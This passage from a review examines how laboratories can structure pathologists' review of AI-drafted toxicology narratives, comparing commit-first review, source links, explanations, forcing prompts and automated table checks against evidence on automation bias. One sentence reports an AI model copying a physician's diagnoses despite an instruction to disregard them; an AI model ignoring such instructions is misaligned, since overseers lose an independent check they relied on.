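In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the principles call for companies to define what the AI is for, match validation and oversight to the risk, document their data and methods, and keep evaluating the system over its life. These are sensible reasons to keep a decision log. But the principles are general and don't specify how long a laboratory should store a draft or what it should record about the reviewer.

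The OECD doesn't appear to have issued a GLP statement on AI. None of the answers it added to its frequently asked questions in August 2026 is about AI, but one, on relational databases, is relevant. Under that answer, laboratories must be able to trace processed data back to the raw data and reconstruct every processing step. If a drafting system queried such a database and omitted the data for two rats, this traceability would make the omission easier to investigate.

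Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias. The high-risk categories cover certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Drafting toxicology reports is not on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to these tools.

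The Act could apply to the audit, however, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A fixed rule that flags sessions under two minutes is unlikely to count as AI, but a model that scores individual pathologists from their logs might.

### Logging as surveillance

Pathologists may object that recording every pause and click is surveillance. Laboratories already log who changed what under GLP, but recording how long a professional looked at a sentence is more intrusive, and no GLP rule discussed here requires it. A manager could also misuse the data, for example to press slow reviewers to work faster, which would defeat the purpose of collecting it.

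The practical objection is that people will click just to look as if they had checked. Suppose pathologists check 80% of the passages that matter and open the data table for 90% of those they check. The table below shows what happens if they also start opening the data table for most of the passages they don't check, because they know someone is counting their clicks. All the numbers are invented.

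| | Before clicking for show | After |
|---|---|---|
| Table opened when the passage was not checked | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a passage was checked if the table was opened | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that it was checked if the table was not opened | 33% | 67% |

Afterwards, an opened table raises the chance that the pathologist checked the passage only from 80% to 82%, so the signal is almost worthless. The laboratory would pay for the logging, and the pathologists would waste time clicking. Minimum reading times would fail in the same way, since anyone can leave a window open without reading it.

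A laboratory can reduce this incentive by setting no targets for time or clicks, reporting results for the whole group, and letting only the quality assurance unit see individual logs. Under GLP, according to the OECD, inspectors may need to read a laboratory's internal quality assurance reports to confirm that the unit works, but must never use them as an easy way to find the laboratory's faults. This lets internal auditors write frankly. Reading-time logs would need similar protection but don't automatically have it. If they are part of a Part 11 audit trail, the FDA can inspect and copy them.

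Some laboratories may therefore prefer not to keep a log that could later show that a pathologist approved a draft in three minutes. But the same log can protect a pathologist who checks a correct draft thoroughly and changes nothing. It can show that they opened the animal records and spent 40 minutes on the draft, which doesn't prove that they checked it but is better evidence than their word alone.

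## Ways of arranging the review so that errors are caught

Besides keeping a decision log of what pathologists do with drafts, a laboratory can change the review itself, for instance when the draft appears or how much of it the AI writes. Nobody appears to have tested such changes on AI-drafted toxicology narratives. The evidence comes from studies of doctors, veterinary radiologists and online participants without expertise, and most of it concerns single answers rather than long texts.

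### Deciding before seeing the draft

The study pathologist normally reads the slides before the AI draft exists, so the draft can't influence the findings in the tables. It can still influence how the pathologist interprets them. The pathologist may not decide which findings are adverse, or what the NOAEL is, until they write the narrative, when they can already see the AI's answer.

In a commit-first review, software hides the draft until the pathologist has saved their own brief conclusions. For the rat study, these might be "single-cell necrosis, adverse, from 30 mg/kg/day; NOAEL 10". When the draft then gives a NOAEL of 30, the conflict is obvious.

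The most relevant test is *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The gap was wider for findings radiologists often disagree about (73% versus 64%) and almost zero for the rest. Experts also disagree about whether a toxicological effect is adverse, so having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's may help most there.

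For the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, the commit-first group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small, and so were the groups. But the commit-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 entries after seeing the flags, although the AI was more accurate overall than they were. Committing first can therefore keep reviewers from accepting correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

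A larger trial with doctors gives some reason to prefer the opposite order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, 82% for those who answered first, and 75% without AI. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other.

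These results reflect average performance with AI that was usually right. A laboratory that uses AI to save writing time, and doesn't expect it to improve the NOAEL, loses little if reviewers make their first judgement before seeing the AI's conclusions. It would lose more if drafting systems became better than pathologists at interpretation.

Experts who commit to an answer first can still be willing to change it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians with AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without it, and they seldom abandoned a correct first answer.

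The greater weakness is that a pathologist who commits to a NOAEL of 30 will find the faulty draft reassuring. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more and accepted them more readily when the recommendations matched their own judgement.

The laboratory should also keep the provisional NOAEL out of the data it gives the drafting system, because the system may copy it, and a copied NOAEL can't serve as a check on the pathologist's. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer.

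Answering first adds little time. Physicians who did so took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was a minute and a half once the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the procedure.

### Linking each statement to its source

A link from a sentence to the data behind it is useful if it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If a click opened the right row and each check took five seconds, the 40 look-ups in the earlier example would take just over three minutes instead of 20.

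Lijo's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. If links halve the average time needed to find an error in his example, from 5 minutes to 2.5, and 10% of drafts contain a serious error, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 8. The share of drafts that go out with an error also halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%.

The link must lead to the data that could contradict the sentence. In the rat study's draft, one sentence reads that necrosis "occurred only at 100 mg/kg/day, in 5 of 10 males". The word "only" is false, because necrosis also occurred at 30 mg/kg/day. A link to just the table cell for 100 mg/kg/day would show a 5, and the sentence would look verified. A link to the whole necrosis row would show the numbers for both doses.

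If the report omits a finding, there is no sentence to link to the table. The laboratory therefore also needs to link each table row to the sentence that reports it, so that software can list the rows the report doesn't mention.

Links to publications are more likely to make a claim seem credible without making it easier to check. To check a paper cited for the claim that liver-cell enlargement is adaptive, the pathologist has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it applies to this drug. That may take longer than judging the enlargement unaided. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, described earlier, usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Showing the exact passage beside the claim would reduce the work, though the pathologist would still have to decide whether it applies.

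The extra work falls mainly on whoever builds and validates the links. It is safer for software to create each link when it retrieves the number than for a language model to choose a plausible source afterwards.

### Explanations and confidence scores

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

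| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

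Only the gain of 12.2 points is statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only when it is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would raise the radiologists' accuracy even if they checked nothing.

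The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. A regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it remains unclear whether that format is better. The rates for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format.

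However, in another randomised experiment, cited in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advice from a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

An explanation might not expose the error in the rat study either. If an earlier step removed the two rats from the data, the model's output could include a sensible explanation that necrosis occurred only at the top dose and that the NOAEL is therefore 30 mg/kg/day. The stated confidence might also be high, since nothing in the model's input contradicts the conclusion. A note from the earlier step that it had dropped findings at 30 mg/kg/day would be far more useful.

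Confidence scores could direct a pathologist to doubtful passages, but they could also discourage the pathologist from checking the rest. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy did not improve on average with AI. Confident AI advice helped when the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Before using confidence scores to decide what to check, a laboratory should find out whether passages with high scores contain fewer errors.

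### Prompts that force a decision

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 non-expert online participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once. The others, depending on the version, had to request the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

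When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. In these cases, forcing raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

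Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 online participants to review AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. The researchers asked some participants to identify an assumption behind the plan, others to say what would happen if a step failed, and others to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

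None of the prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with clicking "Proceed". The paper recommends the assumption prompt, which did better than the what-if prompt, but its adjusted analysis links the assumption prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although over-reliance was highest with it. A laboratory therefore shouldn't choose a prompt by asking users which they like.

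*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A milder approach is to show only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people solving route-finding puzzles and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

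For a toxicology narrative, a prompt should probably ask for something the pathologist has to get from the data. Anyone can tick "I have reviewed this section" without reading it. "What is the lowest dose with necrosis?" is a better prompt, but only if the draft is hidden, because otherwise the pathologist can copy the answer from it. Rajpoot and colleagues want clear rules about which decisions need a person's explicit confirmation, and the NOAEL is an obvious candidate. Prompts on every passage would take time, and pathologists would soon click through them out of habit, so a laboratory should keep them for a few decisions like the NOAEL.

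### Limiting what the AI drafts

The laboratory could let the AI draft only the methods and the incidence summaries (how many animals had each finding) and leave adversity and the NOAEL to the pathologist, who would then have no AI interpretation to defer to. Rajpoot and colleagues call the Materials and Methods section an "easy win", because people make mistakes there in details such as specimen lists and the number of animals examined. But they also want AI to help assess adversity and relevance to humans, which this limit would rule out.

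No study appears to have compared limited drafting with full drafting. The veterinary radiologists' results give limited drafting some indirect support, since seeing the AI's flags early influenced them mainly on findings that experts often dispute.

Incidence summaries drafted by a language model can also lead to errors. The error in the rat study begins with a false statement about incidence, and a pathologist who worked out the NOAEL from that statement would still get 30. Ordinary software could instead fill in a fixed sentence from the table, such as "necrosis occurred in 0, 0, 2 and 5 of 10 males". The pathologist should then use the table to write the interpretation.

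The main drawback of limiting the AI to descriptive passages is that it saves less writing. The limit also changes the edit rate. Suppose the AI drafts a narrative with 80 descriptive passages and 20 interpretive ones, and the pathologist edits four of the descriptive passages and six of the interpretive ones. The edit rate is 10%. If the AI drafts only the descriptive passages, the rate falls to 5% (4 of 80), even though the pathologist checks those passages exactly as before.

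### Checking the draft against the tables automatically

Human review can leave many factual errors in place. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, found that documentation improved but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. Software could remove some of these errors before a person reads the text.

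A consistency check extracts each finding, dose, count and grade from the draft and compares them with the study tables. In the rat study, it would flag necrosis in two males at 30 mg/kg/day, which is in the table but not in the text. It could also apply the rule that if the pathologist has marked necrosis as adverse and it occurs at 30 mg/kg/day, the NOAEL must be below 30. The check has to use the original table, because a check against the filtered data the model received would miss the error.

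Of the five types of planted error, such software could catch a wrong dose group, a wrong grade, an omitted finding and a non-existent reference. It could easily miss a wrong judgement of adversity, because every count can match the table even when the draft calls the necrosis "adaptive" and gives a NOAEL of 100. Rajpoot and colleagues suggest "sanity check" alerts for unusual findings and ambiguities, which might draw attention to the necrosis but couldn't determine whether it is harmful.

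False alarms are the main drawback in daily use. Suppose that one in 100 statements is wrong, and that the software flags 95% of wrong statements and 5% of correct ones. It will raise about five false alarms for every real error, and a busy pathologist may start dismissing every alarm. If the software flags nothing in a draft, the pathologist may wrongly assume that it has checked the interpretation too. The students in Skitka's study often missed what their aid did not flag.

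Automated checks would lower the edit rate, as better drafts do, even if the pathologist checked as carefully as before. Suppose a draft of 100 passages has ten errors, and the pathologist corrects 60% of them and changes nothing else. The edit rate is 6%, and four errors remain. If software first corrects seven of the errors, the edit rate falls to 1.8%, and only about one error remains. However, the errors left for the pathologist may be misjudgements of adversity, and the pathologist may catch fewer than 60% of those.

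### Misleading changes in the edit rate

The other changes could also raise or lower the edit rate without affecting the detection rate. The table gives plausible reasons, but no one appears to have tested any of them on toxicology narratives.

| Change to the review | Why the edit rate might fall | Why the edit rate might rise |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the draft | Software inserts the pathologist's own conclusions into the draft | The pathologist rewords the draft to match their notes |
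| Source links | Linked text looks authoritative, so the pathologist leaves its wording alone | The pathologist spends the time saved on polishing |
| Explanations and confidence scores | The pathologist stops rewording passages with high scores | The pathologist adds cautious wording to passages with low scores |
| Forced decisions | The pathologist has less time left for style | The pathologist makes small edits to show that they engaged with the prompt |

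A laboratory can test a change to its review by giving pathologists drafts with planted errors, some to review the usual way and some the new way. But a small trial could mislead. If they catch 14 of 20 errors the usual way and 18 of 20 the new way, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24). With the same rates in a larger trial, 56 of 80 against 72 of 80, chance would be an unlikely explanation, unless most of the misses came from one or two people.
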